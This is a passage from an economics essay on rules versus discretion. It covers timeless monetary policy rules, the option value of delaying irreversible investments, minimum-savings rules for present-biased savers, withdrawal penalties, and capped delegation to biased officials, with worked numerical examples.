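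Dennis calculates how large the inherited output gap must be for discretion to do better than the timeless rule. With a small κ (0.025) and a weight on output, λ, of 0.5, full commitment, including the first-period exception, reduces the loss by 4.3 per cent relative to discretion. The timeless rule does equally well if the inherited output gap is zero, but it does worse than discretion once the gap exceeds about 0.5 per cent in either direction. Sauer (2010), in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, uses a lower λ of 0.0625 and a κ of 0.02. Starting from normal conditions, the loss is 6.7 per cent lower under the timeless rule than under discretion. Discretion is better with an inherited output gap of 1.5 per cent and a cost shock of 1 per cent, which Sauer considers quite realistic.

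When Sauer averages over starting conditions instead, discretion does better only in unusual economies. If only one parameter changes, the discount factor has to fall below 0.839, the weight on output has to rise above 5.28, or the share of firms unable to change their prices in a given quarter has to exceed 95.9 per cent. Less extreme values can be enough in combination. For example, discretion does better on average with a discount factor of 0.97, a weight on output of 0.25 and 91 per cent of firms unable to change their prices, all values that other economists have used.

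Dennis rejects this kind of average because it ignores the transition from the economy's actual starting point. His measure fixes the current shock and averages only over the inherited output gap. By this measure, discretion tends to win when inflation responds weakly to output and the bank cares a lot about output. The bank must then move output a long way to control inflation, and under the timeless rule it carries large output gaps from one period to the next. The same pattern appears in a larger model with capital and sticky wages, although the gain from discretion may be small.

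Petrella, Rossi and Santoro reply in *Discretion vs. Timeless Perspective under Model-consistent Stabilization Objectives* that discretion is unlikely to do better if the bank's aims are derived from household welfare, even in models with features that should favour it. In the basic model, the price rigidity that weakens output's effect on inflation also makes inflation more harmful to households relative to output gaps. The combination that most helps discretion, a small κ with a large λ, is therefore hard to justify on welfare grounds. This is a good answer to the claim that discretion might be better in general. It is less useful to a bank considering the rule in a deep recession, because a large enough inherited output gap makes any version of the timeless rule worse than discretion.

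Whether such a bank should still adopt the rule depends on whether it can use the first-period exception only once. If it could bind itself today to a complete plan and never review it, it should use the exception, because a plan with the exception is never worse than discretion and beats the timeless rule whenever the inherited output gap is not zero. The timeless rule makes sense for a bank that can commit to a way of making decisions but will keep reviewing the decisions. Such a bank accepts a loss at the start because a procedure that allowed the exception now would justify another at every review. That loss may outweigh the gains from commitment if the economy starts far from normal, since those gains are only a few per cent in these calculations.

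### What "long ago" leaves open

Imagining a planner in the distant past removes the advantage of exploiting expectations that people have already formed, but it does not fully determine what the bank should do now. Svensson and Woodford show that infinitely many paths are timelessly optimal. One bank might calculate what inflation would be today, given every past shock, if it had always followed the rule, while another might start from last period's actual output gap. Both would respond to new shocks the same way and reach the same long-run averages, so the difference between them fades.

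The imagined planner's model of the economy can matter more. In 2012, Woodford supported having the US Federal Reserve return total spending (nominal GDP) to its 1990–2008 trend. McCallum preferred a target that grew about 5 per cent a year from the current level. By 2013, a target that had grown 5 per cent a year from the 2008 level of spending would have been about 15 per cent above actual spending. McCallum called this kind of catch-up a "splurge" and was surprised that the inventor of the timeless perspective supported it, though he accepted that Woodford was addressing a different problem, how to communicate future policy.

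McCallum's analysis assumed that the bank could always stimulate demand. In Woodford's 2010 account, interest rates may fall to zero, where the bank can't cut them further. A promise to make up the shortfall afterwards then softens the slump while it lasts. In one calculation, where the slump lasts 15 quarters, the best plan keeps rates at zero for another year after it ends. A planner in 1990 who foresaw that rates could reach this limit would have had a reason to make this promise, unlike one who used the standard model of the late 1990s, which left the limit out.

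Woodford's approach to model revisions gives the imagined planner today's model and knowledge of the shocks that have happened since. Jensen and McCallum (2010), in *Optimal Continuation versus the Timeless Perspective in Monetary Policy*, also want the bank to use its current understanding of its aims and constraints, but to ignore current conditions, which they argue gives better results on average. An updateless agent ranks policies by its old prior, but neither proposal requires the bank to act on what it believed long ago.

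## The case for waiting: irreversible choices and option value

In the monetary models, a government gains from settling policy early because people act on what they expect it to do. In many decisions, nobody is trying to anticipate the planner. If the planner's aims will also stay the same, binding itself brings no benefit and prevents it from using what it learns later. Economists have measured this loss by studying irreversible acts, such as flooding a valley or building a factory. Adopting a rule that nobody can repeal is also irreversible, so its disadvantages include losing the chance to choose later with better information.

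### Why averages favour the irreversible act

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ask how a government should appraise a canal through Everglades National Park. The usual method is to build if the expected benefits exceed the construction cost plus the value of the lost parkland. This ignores the fact that the government can still build next year if it waits, but cannot bring the park back once it builds.

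Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed which way the resulting error goes, and Claude Henry made the same point that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. A planner can preserve a tract of land (0) or develop it (1) in each of two periods, and development is permanent. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, and θ is an unknown fact that the planner will learn before the second. Developing now is worth

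B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Preserving now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the planner will learn θ and then pick the better use. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages instead calculates

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

This figure is never higher than the correct one, and it is lower if the news might change the planner's choice. The value of developing now is the same by either method, because development leaves no later choice to make. Any error from averaging therefore favours development. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts made this mistake.

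The difference between the last two formulas is the quasi-option value, or the value of learning before the final choice, given that the planner has postponed the irreversible act. The OECD attributes it to a combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. It does not depend on risk aversion. As in Good's theorem, free information cannot hurt, but a planner that has already developed the land can no longer use it.

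### A factory worth delaying

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), illustrate the argument with a factory, an example that Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, had already worked through with sums half as large. The factory costs 1,600 dollars and has no resale value. It earns 200 dollars this year. From next year it will earn either 300 or 100 dollars a year for ever, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now is worth

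−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600.

A firm that waits a year will build only if income rises to 300. The factory will then be worth 300 + 300/0.1 = 3,300, so waiting is worth

½ × (3,300 − 1,600)/1.1 ≈ 773.

The firm should wait, even though the factory would be a good investment if the choice were now or never. Pindyck shows that a firm should wait even if it can hedge all of the price risk, so the result does not depend on risk aversion.

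Waiting is worth 173 dollars more than building now, and Dixit and Pindyck call this difference option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the effect of learning from the effect of delay. If the firm waited but learned nothing, it would build next year for an expected gain of 600, which is worth 545 today, so delay alone costs 55. Learning raises the value of waiting from 545 to 773, and this increase of 227 is the quasi-option value. Subtracting the cost of delay leaves the option value of 173. Fisher had argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005 that they are not.

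The distinction matters because learning can be valuable without being worth the wait. If the factory cost less than about 1,283 dollars, the firm should build at once. At a cost of 1,250, for example, the factory's earnings would be worth only 1,200 today if income fell. The firm would then regret building, but it should still build at once. At a cost of 1,600, it should build at once if the chance of the higher income exceeded 88 per cent.

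### Why only bad news counts

The comparison applies well beyond factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), the working paper behind a 1983 article, concludes that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the factory example, bad news would make the factory worth 1,100 dollars, 500 less than it cost. An even chance of avoiding that loss next year is worth 227 dollars today. Delay costs 55 dollars, which is 200 in lost income minus 145 in saved interest, so the firm should wait.

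The size of the good outcome does not affect how much better it is to wait. If the higher income were 500 a year instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, so waiting would still be better by 173. But if the lower income were 50 instead of 100, waiting would be better by 423. Economists call this the bad news principle. *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments Under Different Regulatory Regimes* (Panteghini and Scarpa, 2001) uses it to explain why a regulated firm makes the same investment choices under an ordinary price cap as under one that tightens when its profits are high.

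Bernanke's rule also limits the case for delay, because uncertainty gives a planner a reason to wait only if it will shrink soon. In one of Bernanke's examples, energy exporters form a cartel that may not last. Investors in an importing country can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, and neither kind can be converted into the other. Investment may collapse while they wait to see whether the cartel survives, even though building machines looks better in every period than holding idle resources. If the investors expected to learn nothing about the cartel, they would have no reason to wait.

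### How far value should exceed cost

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986) consider a project whose value V never stops moving at random. The firm can obtain the project at any time by paying a fixed cost I. Let σ be the volatility of V (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), r the interest rate, and δ the payout (the project's yearly income as a share of its value). The firm misses this income while it waits.

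Suppose the firm invests when V first reaches some threshold C, for a gain of C − I. The right to one dollar at that moment is worth (V/C)ᵇ today, where b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

The right to invest is therefore worth (C − I)(V/C)ᵇ. Choosing C to make this as large as possible gives

C = bI/(b − 1).

With 4 per cent interest, a 4 per cent payout and 20 per cent volatility, the equation for b reduces to b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. A firm offered a project worth 1.9 times its cost should wait. When the project is worth exactly what it costs, the usual calculation gives a net value of zero, but the right to invest later is worth a quarter of the cost.

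The factor of two depends heavily on these numbers. At 30 per cent volatility, which Pindyck considers realistic for many projects, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. At the original volatility but with an 8 per cent payout, it falls to about 1.4, because waiting means giving up more income. McDonald and Siegel also allow for a project that may suddenly become worthless, for example if a rival brings out a better product. In the original case, a 4 per cent chance of this each year would lower the threshold to about 1.6. All these figures assume the right to invest never expires. A right that is about to expire is worth less, and on its last day the firm should invest in any project worth more than it costs.

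### Larger menus and future tastes

The factory's owner knows what it wants and is unsure only about prices, but a planner may also be unsure what it will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. They regard every menu as at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and they may strictly prefer a combined menu to each of its parts. Somebody who knew their future tastes would never have this strict preference, because one of the parts would already contain the item they were going to pick. Kreps proves that the behaviour can be rationalised as that of a person who is uncertain about future tastes. Sadowski writes the value of a menu A as

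V(A) = Σ μ(s) max uₛ(x),

where s is a possible future taste, μ(s) is its weight, uₛ(x) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the items in A. Suppose a diner books a table for next week, is equally likely to want fish or meat, and values the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 7, and one that serves both is worth 10.

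This formula values the menu today using the same utilities that will determine the later choice, so the diner who turns out to want meat is not making a mistake by today's standards. The January saver who prefers a locked account to an open one violates Kreps's assumption, because the open account offers everything the locked one does and more. A person who pays for a smaller menu must expect something other than new information, such as temptation.

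### Evidence that firms wait

If firms follow the theory, greater uncertainty should make investment opportunities more valuable while reducing investment itself. Pindyck thinks this helps explain the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when the oil price fell and future prices became less certain. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. The lower price could explain the fall in development, but on its own it should have made leases cheaper. Pindyck offers this single episode as an illustration and doesn't test other explanations.

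*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* calculates the copper price at which a Canadian mine would invest in capacity under the theory, and tests statistically whether mines' decisions were compatible with it. The model accounted well for both the size and the timing of the investments. But copper mining suits the theory unusually well, because world markets price the metal continuously, so owners and researchers can estimate its volatility. Nobody can observe the value of a constitutional rule or a savings plan in this way, which makes it harder to tell how long a planner should wait before adopting one.

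### When waiting is irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's result is clear-cut because only one of the two acts is permanent. In climate policy, both choices can be irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that the prospect of learning can justify lower emissions today, to avoid irreversible environmental damage, but can also justify less investment in pollution control, to avoid sinking money into equipment that turns out to be useless.

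Suppose a plant that cuts emissions costs 100, and there is an even chance that warming will prove harmless and the plant worthless. If warming is harmful, a plant built now prevents damage of 300, but one built after the planner learns this prevents only 300 − L, because the gas emitted in the meantime stays in the air. Ignoring interest, building now is worth 50 on average and waiting is worth 100 − L/2, so waiting is better only if L is below 100, the cost of the plant. The money spent on an unneeded plant and the damage caused by delay are both irreversible, so the planner has to compare their sizes even when more information is on the way.

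Greater uncertainty can even favour acting sooner. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but conclude that emissions should be curbed immediately when it is large enough. Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, use data on individual firms and past energy transitions to measure the cost of expanding clean energy and retiring fossil-fuel assets. They find a "dirty tail" of assets with especially high emissions. Scrapping these assets sacrifices little capital relative to the pollution it avoids, so the balance between the two irreversibilities differs between assets.

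The case for waiting also assumes that waiting brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. If a planner can only find out whether a field holds oil by drilling a well, it learns nothing by leaving the field untouched, and the value of learning becomes a reason to drill. The case for waiting also depends on preferences over time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that this does not hold for people who are very unwilling to accept uneven consumption from year to year.

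### Other people and later choosers

In the factory example, delay also leaves the factory's prospects unchanged. But a rival might build first, as Pindyck acknowledges, and delay would then cost the firm more than a year's income. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example is harder for advocates of waiting, because delaying the decision on levees encourages people to build there. One party's flexibility can also create uncertainty for others. Pindyck suggests that a government may encourage more investment through stable and credible policy than through tax incentives, because firms hold back while they wait to see what the government will do.

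The remaining assumption is that whoever chooses later will use the news as the planner would. Suppose next year's manager enjoys running factories and will build one even if income falls to 100. Waiting is then worth only 545 dollars to the owner, less than the 600 from building now, because the owner pays for the delay and gains nothing from the news. If the manager might instead follow the owner's wishes, waiting is worth 773 dollars minus 227 dollars times the chance that the manager will build regardless. Waiting is still better than building now as long as that chance is below 76 per cent.

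## The case for limits with freedom inside them: saving

The factory's owner could also forbid the choices that next year's manager is most likely to abuse and leave the manager free to choose among the rest. *Commitment vs Flexibility* shows when this kind of limit is a planner's best option, for a saver whose later self is tempted to overspend. In earlier models of temptation, the saver learned nothing new, so the best plan was to remove every later choice.

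### Present bias

Economists usually model the temptation with a discounting pattern that Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson applied to saving in 1997. A person gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The extra discount on all later periods, 1 − β, is the person's present bias. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 1. The person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because both get the same weight. On day 30, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 88 dollars today, so the person takes the 100.

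In the two-period model, a saver divides resources y between spending now, c, and savings, k, at an interest rate of zero. The earlier self is the planner and values the result at

θU(c) + W(k).

The later self is the agent and values it at

θU(c) + βW(k).

The taste shock θ, which averages 1, measures how much the saver needs to spend now. The two selves agree on what θ means, but only the agent sees it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos show that unobserved income shocks lead to the same mathematics under one common form of utility.

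The planner chooses which pairs (c, k) to allow. This is equivalent to asking the agent to report θ and promising a pair for each report, as long as no agent gains by lying:

θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(θ′)) + βW(k(θ′)) for all θ and θ′.

A person making plans for their later self faces the same problem as a principal who delegates a decision to a better-informed agent. The model also applies to a parent who sets a minimum amount of schooling for a child who likes leisure, and to citizens who limit a government that likes to spend. The model rules out payments between savers, so one with little need cannot subsidise one with great need. The planner can only remove options or attach penalties that waste money (economists' term is "money burning").

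### Two levels of need

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and both utilities are logarithmic. The planner would like to spend a share θ/(1 + θ) of resources, which is 33 per cent when need is low and 60 per cent when it is high. If β is at least 0.58, the planner can offer exactly these two choices. An agent with low need would like to spend more than 33 per cent, but prefers 33 per cent to 60 per cent and so chooses as the planner wants.

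When β is 0.5, the agent with low need would take the 60 per cent option, so the best menu now offers 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. Both figures are higher than the planner would like, but the agent with low need is just willing to take the smaller one, so spending still responds to need.

If β is a third or less, the planner should allow only one choice, which in this example is to spend half. In general, the threshold is the ratio of the low shock to the high one. Below it, an agent with low need wants to spend more than the planner would want an agent with high need to spend. To get the agent to choose differently in the two cases, the planner would have to allow so much spending that a single choice is better.

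### The minimum-savings theorem

With only two possible shocks, the gap between them helps the planner, because an agent who lies has to exaggerate a lot. If θ can instead take any value in a range, the agent can always exaggerate slightly, and the planner cannot get the ideal result for any β below 1.

To find the best menu, write u(θ) and w(θ) for the utilities the agent gets from spending and saving, and let V(θ) = (θ/β)u(θ) + w(θ). If the agent reports truthfully, V rises with θ at the rate u(θ)/β. The planner's payoff at θ is V(θ) − (1 − β)θu(θ)/β. Averaging this over θ and integrating by parts gives

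V(θ_min) + (1/β)∫[1 − G(θ)]u(θ)dθ, where G(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ).

F(θ) is the probability that the shock is at most θ, and f is its density. The planner gains 1 − G(θ) by letting agents with shock θ spend more, after adjusting savings so that nobody wants to lie about their shock.

At the highest shock F is 1, so this term is negative and the planner wants those agents to spend less. But agents with greater need will not accept less spending than agents with smaller need, so the best the planner can do is give everyone above some cut-off θ_p the same pair. The cut-off is where the gains and losses above it sum to zero, which simplifies to

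θ_p/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θ_p].

An agent with shock θ makes the same choices as a planner with shock θ/β. The left-hand side is therefore the need that the agent at the cut-off appears to have, and the right-hand side is the average true need of all agents at or above the cut-off. The planner gives this whole group what it would choose for that average. If the largest possible shock is 1.5 and β is 0.8, agents with shocks above 1.2 want to spend more than the planner would at any shock. Restricting them gives up nothing the planner values, and the optimal cut-off is below 1.2.

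Below the cut-off, the planner may be able to leave agents completely free. This gives a minimum-savings rule, under which the agent must save at least a certain amount but is otherwise free to choose. Amador, Werning and Angeletos prove that such a rule is the best possible menu if G never falls as θ rises towards θ_p, and that otherwise no minimum-savings rule is optimal.

The reason for the condition is easiest to see by deleting part of the menu. Suppose the planner removes all spending levels between those that agents with shocks θ_a and θ_b would choose. Agents near θ_a move down to the lower level, which the planner likes, and agents near θ_b move up to the higher one, which the planner dislikes. If the density falls steeply between the two, more agents move down than up and the deletion pays. With a smooth density, the condition for G amounts to

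θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

The condition therefore allows the density to fall by up to 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ when β is 0.8, and by up to 3 per cent when β is 0.5. A density that never falls always meets the condition. Almost any density meets it if β is close enough to 1, so simple floors are most likely to be optimal when temptation is mild.

The theorem also assumes that need has an upper limit. Suppose instead that needs follow a Pareto distribution, so the probability of a need above x falls in proportion to x^−α. At a β of 0.8, full freedom is best if α is below 5, which means that doubling the size of a need makes it less than 32 times rarer. Wherever the planner sets the cut-off, the agents above it have such large needs on average that the amount the agent at the cut-off spends is too little for them. If α is 5 or more, the planner should allow only one choice.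 The best amount of freedom can thus depend on how common extreme needs are, and a planner has few observations of them to judge by.

The theorem extends to any finite number of periods if each period's shock is independent of the last. If shocks persist, the saver's choice last year reveals something about this year's need. Halac and Yared showed in 2014 that the best rule in that case depends on past choices.

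### A worked case

Take logarithmic utilities again, with θ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The density is flat, so the condition holds and a minimum-savings rule is optimal. The average shock above the cut-off is (θ_p + 1.5)/2, so

θ_p = 1.5β/(2 − β).

A free agent saves a share β/(θ + β) of resources, and the floor is the share saved when θ equals θ_p. When β is 0.8, θ_p is 1, so the floor is 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent. The table gives the results for other values of β. It measures the loss from each arrangement as the share of resources the planner would give up to have the ideal plan instead.

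| β | Cut-off θ_p | Savings floor (%) | How often the floor binds (%) | Cost of full freedom (%) | Cost with the floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 42 | 27 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 44 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 48 | 86 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Fixing savings at half of resources causes a loss of 1.1 per cent at every β, because the agent has no choice to make. When β is 0.8, full freedom is better than fixing savings, and the floor is better than either. At 0.6, full freedom causes a large loss, but the floor is only slightly better than fixing savings. At 0.5, even an agent with the lowest possible need wants to spend half, which is what the planner would choose for the average need. A lower floor would only let agents spend more, so the best floor leaves them no freedom.

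A saver who understands the problem can set up such a floor without a special contract by dividing the money between an ordinary account and one that pays the same return but stays locked until the second period. Amador, Werning and Angeletos show that these two accounts do as well as the most elaborate menu if the planner's estimates are right.

### When wasting money helps

A planner might also let agents spend more if they pay a penalty that nobody receives. Amador, Werning and Angeletos found that, with three possible shocks, burning money in this way can be worthwhile when the middle one occurs. If that shock is rare, money is seldom burned, but the threat of the penalty improves the choices agents make at other times. The supplement to *Commitment vs Flexibility* includes a case in which money burning is optimal only when the middle shock is neither very rare nor very common. But they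 concluded that the planner never needs to burn money when there are only two shocks, or for the highest shocks in a continuous range.

In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, Ambrus and Egorov (2012) identified an unstated assumption behind that conclusion, that the best contract leaves the saver something to consume in each period, whatever the shock. If a contract wastes money when need is high, the planner can normally improve it by moving some of the high-need agent's remaining savings into spending. This puts the wasted money to use without making the offer more tempting to an agent with low need. But the planner cannot do this if the high-need agent already saves nothing.

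For example, suppose a planner with 100 dollars values spending c and saving k at θ√c + √k, and the agent multiplies √k by β = 0.25. The weight θ is 0.75 in normal times and 6 in an emergency, which has a one-in-fifty chance. In normal times the planner would spend 36 dollars and save 64. The agent values this at 6.5 and spending all 100 at 7.5, so if full withdrawal were free, the agent would always withdraw everything. With a 25 per cent penalty, full withdrawal leaves 75 dollars to spend, which the agent values at just under 6.5 in normal times. The agent therefore saves the 64 dollars in normal times and withdraws everything in an emergency, despite the penalty.

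The planner's average payoff under this contract is 13.29, even though the penalty wastes 25 dollars one time in fifty. The best contract with no withdrawals gives 13.16. If full withdrawal carried no penalty, the planner would have to allow spending of 64 dollars in normal times to keep the agent from withdrawing everything then, and the payoff would be 12.96.

The minimum-savings theorem holds if zero savings would be infinitely bad, as with logarithmic utility. The original framework doesn't assume this, and Ambrus and Egorov show that every utility function in it has some parameter values at which money-burning penalties are optimal. With two possible shocks, and where the planner cannot achieve the ideal result, penalties are more likely to be optimal if emergencies are rare or severe. Stronger present bias can make them more or less likely to be optimal. Penalizing high-need agents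 in this way can also be optimal with a continuous range of shocks. The correction also better explains ordinary savings products, since banks charge for early withdrawals from time deposits and many customers pay because they urgently need cash.

### Temptation without a change of mind

The models above take the earlier self's side. Strotz doubted that an outsider could say which self should prevail. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, offer a way round the question, in which one person with constant preferences dislikes being tempted. In their example, somebody decides in the morning where to have lunch. The person prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger but expects to crave the hamburger at lunchtime. Let u be the value of each dish when it is the only one available, and v its pull at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

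max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the dishes on the menu. The diner chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The difference between the strongest pull on the menu and the pull of the chosen dish is the cost of self-control.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish and 5 for the hamburger. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10 and a burger bar is worth 4. At a restaurant with both, the diner chooses the vegetarian dish, because u + v is 10 for that dish and 9 for the hamburger, but the effort of resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value from 10 to 5. If v were 8 for the hamburger, the diner would give in and the menu would be worth 4.

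Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four axioms about choices between menus. The distinctive axiom, Set Betweenness, requires that two menus combined are never better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. This excludes Kreps's uncertain diner, who prefers a restaurant serving both fish and meat to one serving only fish or only meat. It also excludes temptations that grow with the number of tempting dishes. Describing a person who values both commitment and flexibility therefore requires a broader model.

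*Commitment vs Flexibility* provides one by adding taste shocks to these preferences. The value of a menu becomes the average of

max[θU(c) + W(k) + φ(θU(c) + βW(k))] − φ max[θU(c) + βW(k)],

where φ measures how hard temptation is to resist. As φ grows without limit, the saver loses all self-control and behaves like the agent in the basic model. Some minimum-savings requirement is still always part of the best menu, and the condition for it to be the whole of the best menu becomes easier to meet. The floor rises with φ but never exceeds the basic model's floor. Limits now have a second benefit, because removing a tempting option spares the saver the effort of resisting it, even if the saver would have resisted.

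In this theory, removing the hamburger makes the diner unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's theory it helps one self at the expense of another. But Gul and Pesendorfer point out that a person who always gives in to temptation behaves exactly as Strotz's model predicts. We therefore cannot tell from that person's behaviour whether commitment protects a single self from temptation or lets one self overrule another. The case for the planner's standard then depends on a judgement about whose welfare counts.

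### Penalties that somebody receives

The trade-off is so sharp in the basic model partly because penalties destroy money. Suppose a government instead collects them and shares the proceeds equally among all savers. With a withdrawal penalty of 1 − β, an agent who takes a dollar out of savings can spend only β dollars, and will do so until

θU′(c) × β = β × W′(k).

The two βs cancel, leaving the planner's condition, θU′(c) = W′(k). When β is 0.8, a 20 per cent penalty therefore offsets the temptation and still lets spending respond to need.

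Galperti's *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (2015) proves a general version of this for a provider that sells savings plans and can set any schedule of payments. If the provider can observe a customer's bias, it will offer a plan that penalises withdrawals and rewards deposits by just enough to produce the efficient choice in every circumstance. A monopolist will do this just as a benevolent planner would, because a customer who knows about the bias will pay for the best remedy. A contract can sometimes achieve the same result without such payments. Bond and Sigurdsson's *Commitment Contracts* (2018) finds that the main condition is that people who need to consume a lot today should have less use for extra money later.

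The difficulty returns when the provider cannot observe how biased each customer is. Galperti's *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, explains why. A plan for biased savers also attracts unbiased savers, who expect to collect more of the rewards and pay fewer of the penalties. They have this advantage only if the plan leaves some choice, because without choices both types would do equally well. To keep unbiased savers out without paying them too much, the provider makes the plan for biased savers less flexible at both ends. For example, if the efficient plan has a saver deposit 2 or 1, or withdraw 1 or 2, depending on circumstances, the revised plan might have the saver deposit 0.9 in both deposit cases and withdraw 0.5 in both withdrawal cases.

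In this model, a limit on large deposits discourages people who do not need the plan from choosing it. Such a limit would make no sense in the basic model, where the only danger is saving too little. The provider may also have to keep biased savers out of the plan for unbiased ones by adding tempting options that unbiased savers will never use. Galperti notes that American retirement accounts limit both deposits and withdrawals, which fits the theory, although there are other explanations. The model assumes that nobody else will offer the saver a contract that undoes the plan, such as a loan against the locked money.

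Galperti (2015) studies savers who buy several kinds of goods and finds that the planner may want to cap spending on particular goods as well as total spending. These caps on particular goods are useful when the bias is weak, but when it is strong, the planner should use only a minimum-savings rule.

A government designing a compulsory pension system also has to account for people having different degrees of bias. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds this to the model of Amador, Werning and Angeletos and lets the government share out the penalties it collects. If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of 1 − β comes close to the best possible system. If β varies enough and the government can't observe it, two accounts come close, one completely liquid and one locked until retirement.

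These are the two accounts of the basic model, but the argument for them is different. No single penalty suits everyone, and the people with the strongest bias lose far more from having too much freedom than others lose from having too little. The worked case has the same pattern, since lowering β from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the bias (1 − β) two and a half times as large but the loss from full freedom about nine times as large. A government that doesn't know how biased each person is should therefore design the system mainly for the most biased savers. In the 2023 version of *Optimal Illiquidity*, the locked account is large enough to keep consumption almost level between working life and retirement, even if people spend everything else before they retire.

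Adding a third account with a penalty of about 13 per cent, close to the 10 per cent charged on many early withdrawals in the United States, improves the result only slightly. The most biased savers pay most of the penalties and the least biased benefit from the proceeds, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Beshears and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on what any system could achieve. Two or three accounts nearly reach it, so a more complicated system could add little.

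They also assume that savers do not foresee their own bias. Such savers see no reason to lock money away, which is why the deposits in this system are compulsory. The saver in the basic model would choose to lock money away, so the market could supply the best arrangement.

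## The case for limits with freedom inside them: officials

A legislature that delegates a decision to an official has much the same problem as the saver, except that the official is the one tempted. The official knows more than the legislature and wants something different, and the legislature often cannot use payments to align their interests. Bengt Holmström first analysed this delegation problem in 1977. The legislature chooses a set of permitted actions, and the official picks one after learning the facts.

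### The quadratic example

Suppose the right budget depends on a number θ that only the agent sees, and that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent wants a budget of θ and the planner wants θ − b, where b is the agent's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want.

If the planner fixes the budget, the best choice is ½ − b, the average of what it wants, and its average loss is 1/12, the variance of θ. If the agent has full discretion, the budget is always too high by b and the loss is b². The planner can also set a cap, c. Agents with θ below c then choose θ, and the rest choose c. The best cap equals the average of what the planner wants from the agents who are held to it:

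c = (1 + c)/2 − b, so c = 1 − 2b.

Free agents cost the planner b² each. Adding the loss from agents at the cap gives

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Best cap | How often the cap binds (%) | Loss with a fixed budget | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 60 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

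With a bias of 0.1, discretion works well and the cap improves on it only slightly. With a bias of 0.3, a fixed budget is better than discretion, but the cap cuts the loss by about a third compared with either. A planner who considered only full discretion and a fixed budget would then fix the budget and throw away useful information.

The agent has no freedom once b reaches ½. At that point the cap is 0, which is the budget the agent wants when need is lowest, so the agent chooses the cap at every level of need. If b is larger, the agent wants more than the planner's average preferred budget even when need is lowest, and the planner should set a single budget of ½ − b.

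Removing a range of budgets below the cap would not help here, although it can in the savings model. Removing a range of width ε leaves the average budget the same but makes the budget fit θ less closely, which adds ε³/12 to the loss whatever the bias is.

### When an interval is the best menu

That argument depends on θ being evenly spread. For other distributions, with F and f defined as in the savings model, Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give a test based on what they call the backward bias,

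T(θ) = F(θ) × (θ − E[z − b | z ≤ θ]).

The bracket compares what an agent at θ wants with what the planner wants, on average, from agents whose need is θ or less. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the result that the best menu is a single interval or a single action if T is strictly convex. The slope of T is F(θ) + bf(θ), so T is strictly convex if this sum rises with θ. Replacing b with the saver's bias, (1 − β)θ, gives the condition in the minimum-savings theorem.

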